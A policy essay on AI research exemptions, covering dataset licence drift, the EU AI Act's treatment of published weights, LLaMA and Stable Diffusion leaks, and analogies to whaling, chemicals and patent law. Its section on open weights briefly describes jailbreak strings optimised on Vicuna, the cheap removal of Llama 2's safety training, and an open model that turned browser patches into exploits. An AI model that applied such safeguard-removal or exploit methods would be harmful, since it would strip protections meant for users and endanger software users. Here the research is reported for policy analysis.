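In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and lawyers led by Shayne Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators. Many of these datasets were used to fine-tune language models. The group compared the licences the creators had chosen with those shown on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence more than 70 percent of the time, and when they did show one, it was wrong more than half the time.

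A company that checks the hosting site in good faith could therefore use research-only data in a product without knowing it. This is a simpler explanation than deliberate laundering for how much research data ends up in products, though it also gives companies a convenient excuse. The audit measured how accurate the labels were, not how many products contained restricted data.

The group's next audit, presented at a conference in 2025, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Less than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but over 80 percent of the content in widely used datasets came from sources with non-commercial restrictions. A dataset's creator may therefore have offered it to companies on looser terms than the owners of the source material had allowed. Whether those restrictions are enforceable depends on the contract and on copyright exceptions, so the 80 percent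 figure doesn't measure illegal use.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), James Jewitt and colleagues traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of the steps from model to application, developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. The study covered only public code. Companies that keep their software private may be more careful because they have lawyers, or less careful because outsiders can't check.

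### Why withdrawal fails

Two years after MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn, Peng and colleagues found the full dataset still available from two file-sharing and archive sites. Five derived datasets still contained original images, and 20 repositories offered trained models. Microsoft had removed the official copy of the licence along with its own copy of the data, so anyone who found the data elsewhere was less likely to learn that it was only for non-commercial research.

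Researchers also had good reason to keep looking for datasets that had been taken down, because they have to test a new method on the same data as earlier methods to show that it is better. One student asked on Reddit for a copy of DukeMTMC, explaining that every paper on their thesis topic used it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences.

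A clearer announcement of DukeMTMC's withdrawal might have helped. One of its creators apologised in Duke's student newspaper for filming outdoors and sharing the footage without protections, both of which broke the university's ethics guidelines. But the dataset's website simply disappeared. The creators of Tiny Images, a collection withdrawn over offensive labels, asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. Such a request can influence conferences and honest researchers, but it has much less effect on a company that has never published a paper about its product.

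In one sense, LAION had more control over its data than Microsoft did, because its dataset consisted of links, which stop working when a website removes the picture. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected images of child sexual abuse among the entries in LAION-5B. LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 published a cleaned version without 2,236 of the links. Developers who had already downloaded the images still had them. The correction also did not change Stable Diffusion, whose weights had by then spread widely.

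Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model as well as the data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face recognition models that it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum held both the pictures and the models, so the order had to reach only one company. If a dataset has been released publicly, a regulator would first have to find everyone who had trained a model on it, and then everyone who had downloaded one of those models.

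*FunFace* (2026), a paper on face recognition, commits to not distributing withdrawn or restricted datasets. It also promises to release trained models, and does not rule out training them on such data. A person who finds their photograph in a dataset can ask its holder to delete it, but if a model was trained on somebody else's edited copy of the dataset, the model's holder may have no way of knowing that the person was ever in that copy.

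## Model weights released for research

Exempt work can reach commercial use very quickly through open weights, which are model weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. A company that downloads a trained model's weights can start building a product the same day, without paying to train a model as it would if it had only a research dataset. Researchers often publish weights alongside a paper, and it is disputed whether doing so ends the research exemption.

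### Whether uploading a model ends the exemption

Wernick and Meding argued at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, that a team that uploads its model to a public site such as Hugging Face may lose both research exemptions in the EU AI Act, even if it only wanted a publication. Article 2(6) exempts a model put into service solely for science, but publishing a model is different from putting it into service. Article 2(8) exempts work on a model only until the developer places the model on the market.

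They also ask whether uploading weights is part of research. The Oxford English Dictionary defines research as systematic investigation, and a team can finish an investigation without publishing its model. A dictionary is a weak basis for a legal conclusion, but their main argument doesn't depend on the definition. Even if publication is part of science, Article 2(6) refers only to putting a model into service.

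Losing the exclusions matters only for high-risk systems, prohibited systems and general-purpose models. A team that publishes a model for counting birds in photographs would probably have no duties either way.

In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) partly supports Wernick and Meding. It lists the first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market, and it treats the developer, not the site hosting the file, as the provider. But it says the examples depend on the Act's definitions, which require a commercial activity. An upload can therefore count as placing a model on the market, but the Commission doesn't settle whether a university's upload does.

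The same guidelines also spare many academic teams because most universities adapt an existing language model instead of training their own. The Commission regards someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model behind the résumé ranker took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, so the university team would have needed almost 6 × 10^23 to reach that threshold. Its fine-tuning used a tiny fraction of this. The team could still be the provider of a high-risk system if it published a working hiring tool.

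The Act applies to any provider whose model reaches the EU market, including researchers outside Europe, and ICML's ethics rules require authors to comply with it. According to the Commission, if a foreign developer clearly excludes use of its general-purpose model in the EU and another company builds the model into a European product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider instead of the developer. An American university could add this exclusion to its licence, but it would also prevent European scientists from using the model.

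### Commerce, products and freedom of science

The most promising objection to Wernick and Meding is that academic release is not a commercial activity. They answer that "commercial" must be read broadly because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety. They also point out that the Act exempts deployers' personal, non-professional use but has no such exemption for providers. They infer from this that lawmakers meant to cover professional activity generally, including scientists' work.

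That inference is doubtful. Deployers need an exemption for private use because their duties apply even when their use isn't commercial. Providers need one less, since supplying a model outside a commercial activity doesn't count as placing it on the market. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*, an August 2025 guide for the Hugging Face community, contradicts Wernick and Meding. It states that many researchers who develop general-purpose models for science fall entirely outside the Act, as does development outside commercial activity.

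The guide's reading seems better for a single upload by a university team. It is harder to defend for a laboratory that regularly publishes models with a corporate partner, and harder still for a company's own research unit, whose free models can attract customers and staff. The European Commission's *Recital 103* page states that using an open repository does not in itself amount to monetisation. This only partly helps researchers, because the Act also covers models that a company supplies free of charge.

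Another reply is that the Act regulates products rather than the knowledge that science produces. EU product-safety law generally applies to finished goods, and the weights released with a paper are often unfinished. Wernick and Meding respond that the Act goes beyond ordinary product law by protecting rights, and that nobody can say when an AI system is finished if it may keep adapting after deployment. The point about adaptation doesn't apply to most published weights, which stay as the team released them. A better response is that the Act's duties depend on whether someone supplies a model, and once someone does, a company can build on it even if it is unfinished.

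The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects freedom of science, so one could argue that lawmakers left publication unregulated by not mentioning it. Wernick and Meding reject this because lawmakers protected science through specific exclusions, and none of those covers publication. They are right that a court can't add an exclusion. But EU courts interpret legislation in line with the Charter where its wording allows, and the term "commercial activity" leaves room for such an interpretation.

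Wernick and Meding accept that some models may be too dangerous for anyone, including scientists, to publish freely, but they object that the Act is a poor way to identify those models. Its duties would make scientists complete paperwork meant for manufacturers, and are not designed to determine which research models should stay private.

### The open-source exemption and research-only licences

An open-source licence doesn't solve these problems for a university that publishes a hiring tool, because the exemption for open-source AI systems, reproduced on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* page, excludes high-risk ones.

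For general-purpose models, the exemption removes only some duties. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider that releases its model under an open-source licence doesn't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or prepare information for companies that build on the model. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, because weights reveal little about either. If a model poses systemic risk, the provider gets no exemption.

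A Swiss consortium is one of the few public bodies to have trained a large model from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that the consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. The model is called Apertus, and its largest version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. That is well above the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model but below the 10^25 at which the Act presumes systemic risk. If the release counts as commercial, the consortium would still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content, but not the other documentation.

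Specialised models get a further concession. According to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, people who publish components other than general-purpose models under an open-source licence should not have duties towards the companies that use them. If the résumé ranker is too narrow to be general-purpose, the university could refuse to explain the ranker's training data to the software company, which is fair to an unpaid research team but hard on the company.

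To qualify as open-source under the Act, a licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission cites research-only terms as an example of a disqualifying restriction. A university that forbids commercial use because it fears misuse could therefore have more paperwork than one that permits almost everything. Wernick and Meding note that a research-only label may help keep a system out of the high-risk class, but that the same restriction means a general-purpose model does not count as open-source.

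The rule is sensible because the exemption rewards developers for releasing something that others can build on, which research-only terms largely prevent. Such terms can also be part of a sales strategy, and the Commission counts free academic use combined with paid commercial licences as a form of monetisation. Developers worried about harm can ban specific dangerous uses, if the bans are proportionate, or check users' identities before they download the model, and still keep the exemption. A research-only release may carry no duties anyway if it isn't commercial.

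The exemption can be too generous in other cases. *Red Teaming AI Policy* predicts that companies could use it while keeping important details secret. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The Act's exemption requires a company to publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, so the company can qualify without publishing the training data.

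### LLaMA, from approved researchers to the public

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on 24 February 2023. Its licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta considered applications from universities, governments, civil society groups and industrial laboratories case by case. Meta reported that the 13-billion-parameter version beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most tests.

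On 3 March, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta got some copies and download tools removed, but it could not delete files from thousands of private computers. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, so people could now use LLaMA without Meta's approval or a data centre.

Stanford researchers released Alpaca on 13 March. They made it by further training Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers, which they generated with an OpenAI model. The project cost less than $600. In a small blind comparison, Alpaca won 90 times and the OpenAI model 89 times. The team limited Alpaca to academic research because of Meta's licence, OpenAI's ban on using its output to build competing models, and the lack of adequate safety measures. The team soon took down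 the public demonstration but left the data and training code online.

At the end of March another academic group announced Vicuna, a LLaMA derivative trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. To respect Meta's licence, the group published only the difference between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. Users needed LLaMA's weights to reconstruct the model, and these had been easy to find since the leak.

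The licences did restrain some companies. The first version of Dolly, a chatbot from the software company Databricks, relied on the Alpaca data, which came with OpenAI's restrictions. In April Databricks had its employees write 15,000 training examples so that it could release Dolly 2.0 for commercial use. Companies with lawyers and reputations to protect had good reason to obey terms that anonymous users could ignore.

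The Commission's one-third test for modified models relies on compute, which can badly underestimate how much a model's behaviour changed, as Alpaca shows. Training the smallest LLaMA took about 4 × 10^22 operations, below the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model. Even if the model had counted as general-purpose, the Stanford team's fine-tuning used about 500 times too little compute to make the team a new provider under the test. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight chips and at most 2.7 × 10^19 operations, but it turned a program that continued text into an assistant that followed instructions.

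In June, two American senators wrote to Meta that it should have expected LLaMA to spread because it had protected the release so weakly. On 18 July, Meta published Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Businesses with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and Meta banned military uses.

Reuters reported on 1 November 2024 that Chinese researchers, including some at institutes of the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised. On 4 November, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors.

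The report established that researchers had built and tested a military tool, not that soldiers had used it. The team had trained it on only 100,000 military dialogues, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. China also had capable models of its own by then, so Llama may have made little difference. But Meta had no practical way to enforce its licence against a foreign army, however the researchers had obtained the weights.

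If the AI Act had applied in 2023, Meta would probably have triggered it a week before the leak, when it supplied the models to approved outside researchers. A company can act commercially without charging, although Meta might have argued that the release was part of its research.

### Stable Diffusion's route out of the university

Stable Diffusion began as an academic method for generating images with less computation. Researchers at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, Heidelberg University and the company Runway described the method, called latent diffusion, in December 2021. Earlier diffusion models usually removed noise from a full-size image, one step at a time. Latent diffusion compressed images first, removed the noise from the much smaller version, and then expanded the result. This reduced computation enough for the finished model to run on a good home graphics card.

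On 10 August 2022, Stable Diffusion's developers and their sponsor, Stability AI, offered the model's weights only to researchers, and somebody soon leaked them on 4chan. The public release came on 22 August, 12 days after the research release, under a licence that allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses.

The developers also supplied a filter for sexual images, but users who ran the model at home could switch it off by editing the code. The licence had forbidden users from generating images of child abuse from the start. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images, reported nearly 3,000 illegal AI-generated ones from a single dark-web forum. It warned that offenders could download everything they needed and generate images offline, where nobody could detect them.

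No single organisation controlled later versions of Stable Diffusion. In October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 while Stability AI was holding it back, partly to reduce illegal uses. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove the file, then withdrew its request. Runway deleted its copy in 2024, but other users had already uploaded duplicates. When a university and several companies develop a model together, any partner that has the weights and the right to publish them can release the model, even if a more cautious partner objects.

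Some of the original researchers later founded Black Forest Labs, a German company. In August 2024 it published the weights of an image generator, FLUX.1 [dev], on tighter terms. The licence allows non-commercial use, and the company sells commercial licences.

### A speech model that Microsoft withdrew in 2025

Microsoft's researchers released VibeVoice, a model that turned scripts into realistic conversations of up to 90 minutes with as many as four speakers, in August 2025. Microsoft said the model was intended only for research and development and advised against using it in real-world applications without further testing. But the company released it under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell what it covers.

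On 5 September Microsoft disabled the project's public code repository. It said people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" but gave no details. Other developers had already copied the code and weights, and the licence allowed them to keep sharing both. Microsoft had added a spoken disclaimer and a hidden watermark to the audio, but these protections are less reliable when users can edit the software.

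A research-only licence would not have brought the copies back either, but it would have given Microsoft a legal claim against companies that used them commercially and warned later users about the limits. By choosing the MIT licence, Microsoft gave up most of its power to enforce the intentions it had stated in a separate document.

The table compares these releases' terms with the Commission's guidelines. It considers only the licences, and assumes that each model would count as general-purpose.

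| Release | Terms | Open-source licence under the guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, February 2023 | Non-commercial research by approved applicants | No |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Commercial use, with separate permission for the largest companies | No, because of the limit on user numbers |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Commercial use, with a list of banned uses | Probably, if the bans are proportionate safety terms |
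| FLUX.1 [dev], August 2024 | Non-commercial use, with paid commercial licences | No |
| VibeVoice, August 2025 | Almost any use | Yes |

### Restrictions that disappear downstream

Developers can also lose track of a licence without any leak, as Jewitt and colleagues found when they traced licences from datasets to models to applications. From Hugging Face records up to 22 April 2025, they chose 9,112 popular models, each with more than 20 "likes", and searched GitHub, a code-sharing site, for Python programs that named them. They kept only the 6,999 models that at least one program ran, rather than just mentioned in a comment.

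They then compared the licences at each step. They counted a conflict when the later licence was incompatible with the earlier one, usually because a developer had applied permissive terms to something that depended on work under stricter terms. They repeated the comparison using the compatibility rules behind the EU's licensing tool.

| Step | Links checked | Conflicts found | Conflicts under the EU's rules |
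|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5 percent | 12.1 percent |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5 percent | 3.2 percent |

The two sets of rules differ so much at the second step because the EU's tool was designed for ordinary software. Jewitt and colleagues added licences written for AI models, which often forbid particular uses and require applications to pass on the original terms. Projects that replaced such a licence with a permissive one account for 85 percent of the conflicts at this step.

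Non-commercial terms are a much smaller part of the total. The most common patterns include 12,646 cases, about 3.5 percent of the links, in which an application gave permissive or public-domain terms to work that used a non-commercial model. The headline figure of 35.5 percent therefore greatly overstates how often applications drop research-only restrictions. But when a model did have non-commercial terms, only 6.7 percent of the linked applications kept them.

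Some of these conflicts may not be breaches, because a developer's licence normally covers only the developer's own code. If an application downloads a model from Hugging Face each time it runs, the model's original terms bind the user, whatever the application's licence permits. But a business that sees only the permissive licence may assume it can sell everything in the package.

Jewitt and colleagues estimate that developers could fix 86.4 percent of the conflicts at the application step by choosing a different licence. But a new licence on the application can't permit commercial use of a non-commercial model, so a company that wants to sell a product built on one has to find another model or ask the owner for permission.

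### What open weights offer researchers

Open weights allow experiments that a company's interface usually doesn't. Researchers can measure the activity inside a model, change one part and see how its answers change. In July 2023 a team from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions used Vicuna, a derivative of a leaked research model, to find strings of text that made models give answers that their safety training was meant to prevent. The team needed the weights to calculate which changes to the text would work best. Many of the strings also worked on closed commercial models such as ChatGPT.

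Researchers with their own copy of a model's weights can also repeat an experiment years later. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a coding model that about 100 academic papers relied on. After protests, it kept the model available to researchers, but a university that depends on a company's interface can't count on the company to do this.

Other groups use open weights where companies see little profit. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and an application that lets East African farmers diagnose disease in cassava leaves offline. A research-only licence might rule out the second project if the farmers sell their crops, depending on how the licence defines commercial use.

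The same access lets anyone remove a model's safeguards. In October 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported that they had undone the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, without much loss of ability. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can correct such a flaw for every user at once, but a developer that has published its weights can only release a better version, which users may not adopt.

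The danger from a published model can also grow after its release, as users train it further and connect it to new tools. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports an October 2026 experiment with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. The model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Defenders can use the same model to find flaws earlier, but an attacker has to succeed only once, and nobody can withdraw the attacker's copy. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test for dangerous abilities before publication, while they can still decide not to publish.

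How much a developer achieves by withholding a model depends on what else people can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the best open one on an index of test results. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but by this method a model falls a day further behind every day until another open model overtakes it.

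Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. As Raschka points out, companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

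A company that keeps its best model closed delays public access to similar general abilities by months rather than years. That time is still valuable if software makers use it to repair flaws. A university that withholds an ordinary language model well behind the frontier probably prevents very little harm, because people can already download better ones. Withholding a specialised model, such as one that designs viruses, could prevent more harm, because such a model might do poorly on every general index and still give its users an ability that no other published model has.

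## What research exemptions in other fields show

Courts have hardly begun to interpret the research exemptions in AI law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* found little documented avoidance of the AI Act because the Act is so new, so it looked for precedents in older fields. Two of its examples are research exemptions: the permit for scientific whaling in a whaling treaty and the experimental-use defence in American patent law. EU chemicals law and American rules on medical tests are also useful comparisons, because regulators there have had to decide where research ends and a product begins.

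### Whaling and the test of reasonable scale

Article VIII of the 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets a government give its own nationals a permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" (International Court of Justice, *Summary of the Judgment of 31 March 2014*, 2014). The government sets the number of whales and the conditions, the treaty's other rules don't apply to the hunt, and the permit holder may sell the meat. Scientists advising the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which the treaty created, can comment on a proposed permit but can't block it.

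This permit became much more valuable after the IWC voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. Japanese ships killed more than 6,700 minke whales over the programme's 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia took Japan to court over JARPA II in 2010.

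Australia wanted the Court to define scientific research by four criteria, including peer review and the use of lethal methods only where nothing else would work. The Court declined because it thought the criteria described good research rather than the meaning of the treaty's words, and it offered no definition of its own. It accepted that JARPA II broadly involved scientific research, then examined whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. The relevant factors included the number of whales killed, how Japan had chosen that number, how the actual catch compared with the target, and the programme's timetable, scientific output and cooperation with other researchers.

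Under this test the judges didn't have to establish anyone's motives. The head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee in 2012 that the programme was needed for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". The Court held that officials could have such motives without losing the exemption, as long as the research aims alone justified the scale of the killing. Japan could also sell the meat to fund the research, but it couldn't kill extra whales to raise more money.

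In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice ruled against JARPA II partly because its catches fell far short of its targets. Japan reached its target of 850 minke whales only in the first season, and by 2012–13 the catch was down to 103, about 12 percent of the target. Over seven seasons, its ships killed 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan nevertheless kept the same targets and aims, which included modelling how the three species compete for food. It argued that smaller catches could still give useful results, which made the Court doubt that it had ever needed 850 minke whales. The full judgment also records that the killing of about 3,600 minke whales had led to two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of the whales.

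The Court ruled against Japan by twelve votes to four and ordered it to revoke the programme's permits. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf* called the test an "extraneous and undefined standard of review" and argued for relying on the treaty and its guidelines. The objection has some force, because a scientist planning a study can't easily predict what a court will later consider reasonable. But when a treaty lets each government set its own numbers, a court has little to apply besides reasonableness.

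### What Japan did after the judgment

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season and drew up a new programme, NEWREP-A. The *Outline of the Plan for the New Scientific Whale Research Program* (Fisheries Agency of Japan and Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2015) addresses many of the Court's criticisms. The programme targets only minke whales, takes 333 a year, and ends after 12 years, with a review after six. The plan gives a specific reason for killing the whales, which is to learn their ages and so estimate when they mature. Japan also promises to test non-lethal methods.

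Outside experts had reviewed the proposal and concluded that it did "not demonstrate the need for lethal sampling", according to Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015). Japan went ahead, and its fleet returned in March 2016 with 333 whales. WGBH's *Japanese fleet kills 333 whales in the Antarctic* (2016) describes this as an apparent violation of the ruling, but that is doubtful because the Court had banned permits only under JARPA II. It only expected Japan to consider its reasoning before issuing other permits.

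Australia couldn't easily bring a second case because Japan had withdrawn its consent to the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about marine life in October 2015. Other countries were left with the procedures of the UN's law of the sea convention. A year later the IWC voted 34 to 17 for stricter reviews of research permits, but Le Roux (2016) notes that the resolution was not binding and that the commission has no power to police or penalise its members.

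Japan left the treaty on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next month. According to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan’s continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*, the hunt is limited to Japan's own waters, and the country's Antarctic research now uses only non-lethal methods. The change in methods doesn't prove that the earlier killing was unnecessary, because the current programme studies the whales' numbers and movements, not their ages. The moratorium remains in force. A proposal that could have led to its end was withdrawn at the IWC's meeting in October 2026 (Alberts, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

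The Court's approach is attractive for AI because the AI Act leaves "scientific research" undefined, and a regulator could compare a project's scale with its stated aims without defining the term. But the judgment came 27 years after the first research hunt, too late for most of the whales, and Japan could then design a new programme around the Court's criteria. The government that wanted the whales also issued the permits, much as AI companies decide which of their own models fall under their safety policies.

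Scale is also weaker evidence of purpose in AI, because a developer can nearly always describe a failure rare enough to justify a large release. Suppose a company releases a chatbot as a research preview to find out how often it gives dangerous advice. If the true rate is about 1 percent, a random sample of roughly 38,000 conversations would measure it to within a tenth of a percentage point, with 95 percent confidence. A preview with a million users looks excessive for that purpose. If the company is instead looking for a failure that happens once in a million conversations, it needs about three million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing it even once.

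### Chemicals and the one-tonne limit

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, sets fixed quantity limits, so companies don't have to wait for a court to decide what is reasonable. A company must normally register a substance once it makes or imports a tonne or more of it a year. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or chemical research carried out under controlled conditions in a volume of less than one tonne a year.

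Most research on that scale would not need registration anyway. The exemption matters more for substances that REACH restricts or allows only with special authorisation, because those rules can apply to much smaller amounts. For example, a university can study a few grams of a restricted solvent that a manufacturer could not put in a paint stripper.

The tonnage limit is a crude measure of danger, since a kilogram of one substance may be deadlier than a tonne of another. The requirement to work under controlled conditions partly makes up for this. According to European Chemicals Agency guidance quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a laboratory must have measures to minimise or control people's exposure and the risks to the environment. For example, it might collect the waste and let only qualified staff handle the substance. Matteo Pistillo suggests that these controls may be one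 reason why REACH regulates scientific research more lightly than product development.

Companies that have moved on to developing a product can use a separate exemption for "product and process orientated research and development". It covers work such as pilot plant trials, which may need far more than a tonne.

| | Scientific research | Product-oriented research |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Less than 1 tonne a year | No fixed cap, but the company must estimate the amount |
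| Notice to the agency | None | Required for a tonne or more a year, normally at least two weeks before work starts |
| Who may handle the substance | Whoever the laboratory's controls allow | The company and the customers it lists |
| Duration | No limit | Five years |
| Extension | Not needed | Up to five more years, or ten for medicines and for substances not placed on the market |

Suppose a company invents a coating for cars. It can make 200 kilograms a year in its laboratory without notifying anyone. To make 40 tonnes for trials at two car factories, it must notify the agency and name both customers. The agency can require that only the listed companies' staff handle the coating, that the public never gets it, and that the company collects what is left when the exemption ends. If the trials succeed, the company must register the coating before selling it.

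The REACH exemption for product development lets a company work on a commercial scale without presenting the work as pure science, while the agency learns who has the substance and when the exemption should end. The EU AI Act's pre-market exclusion also covers product development, but it requires no notification or list of recipients and has no time limit.

The rules still have weaknesses. Registration depends on how much each manufacturer or importer handles, so a corporate group might divide production among its subsidiaries to keep each below a tonne. REACH also relies on companies to measure their quantities honestly, and inspectors won't know whether a laboratory's conditions are controlled unless they visit it. REACH has had no test case as prominent as the whaling judgment, which could mean that the limits are clear or that few people have checked whether laboratories respect them.

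### Medical tests labelled "research use only"

American rules for medical tests depend much more on a label. A manufacturer can sell a chemical, instrument or kit that is still in the laboratory research phase without the review that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for many diagnostic products. The label must read "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures," and the manufacturer must not present the product as an effective diagnostic test.

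Hospitals and commercial laboratories bought these products and used them on patients anyway, often in tests they had designed themselves. Some had a good reason, because a rare disease may have no approved test. But patients could receive a diagnosis based on a product whose accuracy the FDA had never examined.

In June 2010 the FDA wrote to Illumina, a maker of DNA-analysis equipment. Illumina had supplied chips labelled for research to companies, including 23andMe, that sold genetic tests to the public. The agency objected that Illumina knew how its customers were using the chips. A year later, the agency proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers should not sell research-only products to laboratories they know will use them for diagnosis, and should stop if they find out later.

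Manufacturers and laboratories protested that this would make suppliers police their customers and could deprive patients of useful tests. The FDA dropped the proposal from its final guidance in November 2013. Instead, it said it would consider all the circumstances of a sale, including the manufacturer's advertising, its instructions for interpreting patients' results and any help it gave a laboratory in preparing a diagnostic test. A research label would not protect a company whose conduct showed that it intended its product for clinical use.

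This standard works well against a manufacturer whose sales staff visit clinics, but less well when the manufacturer leaves dealing with clinics to the laboratory. The FDA has long refrained from enforcing its requirements on most tests that laboratories design for their own use. It issued a rule in 2024 to regulate these tests more fully, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. The manufacturer could therefore point to its label, and the laboratory could say it was selling a service rather than a device.

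A developer's marketing can likewise be evidence that a "research only" AI model is meant for hiring. There is much less such evidence when a university uploads weights and never communicates with the people who download them. Illumina also had to keep shipping chips, because each test used one up, and the FDA could press it to stop, whereas a recruiter needs to download a model only once.

### Madey v. Duke and the university that did research for a living

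American patent law has a research exemption that judges created. In 1813 Justice Joseph Story wrote that lawmakers could not have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine merely for "philosophical experiments", which then meant scientific ones. Many universities later assumed the exemption protected their non-commercial research.

John Madey, a physicist, held patents on equipment for a type of laser and ran a laser laboratory at Duke University. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director in 1997, and he resigned the following year. The university kept using the equipment, and Madey sued. The trial court largely accepted Duke's defence that it was a non-profit institution doing academic research.

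The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, rejected that reasoning in 2002. It held that the defence covers only work done for amusement, idle curiosity or strictly philosophical inquiry. The court reasoned that research projects further a university's "legitimate business", which includes educating students and attracting grants and faculty. Neither Duke's non-profit status nor the lack of a commercial product settled the matter. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2003.

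The court was right that a non-profit university has interests of its own in research, and this reasoning would prevent a company from gaining an exemption simply by giving its work to a university. But the court read the exemption so narrowly that almost no professional research qualifies, which is the opposite of the problem with whaling. *Red Teaming AI Policy* mentions that defendants have tried and failed to use the defence for work that brings in revenue.

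The ruling seems to have changed laboratory work little. In a 2005 survey of American academics in biomedicine, John Walsh, Charlene Cho and Wesley Cohen found that only about 5 percent regularly checked for patents that might affect their research. About 1 percent reported that a patent had delayed their work by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project because of one. Patent owners rarely had much to gain from suing academic scientists.

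AI researchers may not be as lucky under a narrow exemption if university lawyers are too cautious to rely on a regulator's tolerance. Lax enforcement also protects researchers only until they anger someone who can enforce the rule, as happened to Duke.

Congress had already taken a more practical approach to one kind of patented research in 1984, when it allowed companies to use a patented invention for work reasonably related to preparing information for the FDA, such as the tests a generic drug needs for approval. The exemption applies to universities and drug companies alike. Its purpose is clear, and an outsider can check it because the FDA's requirements determine what information a company needs. The exemption doesn't cover research done only to understand how an invention, such as a laser, works.

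### What regulators could count

A court could compare Japan's whaling research plan with its catch partly because a whale can be killed only once and Japan published catch figures that even its critics could use. A chemicals agency can ask a company to collect leftover solvent partly because solvent takes up space, costs money to make and runs out.

| Older field | What an authority can count or check | Nearest equivalent in AI | Why it is less reliable |
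|---|---|---|---|
| Whaling | Whales killed, compared with the target | Number of users or test conversations | A search for rare failures can justify almost any number |
| Chemicals | Tonnes a year and a list of recipients | Training compute and a list of approved users | Compute doesn't limit later use, and any recipient can make copies |
| Medical tests | Repeat orders, sales visits and instructions | Downloads, marketing and documentation | One anonymous download may be enough |
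| Patents | Whether someone used the invention | Whether someone used the model | Private use of a downloaded model leaves little public trace |

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to tonnage, but it measures what was used to train a model, not how many copies are in circulation. The 8-billion-parameter résumé ranker takes up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on a cheap memory stick. A thousand companies could copy it without using any more training compute, and no agency could arrange to collect the leftover copies.

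The comparison is less discouraging while a developer keeps the model on its own computers, because the developer's records of users and requests can be more detailed than anything a chemicals inspector sees. But the developer owns those records, so a regulator needs a right to inspect them, and they become incomplete once anyone else has the weights.

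## How to write an exemption that is hard to abuse

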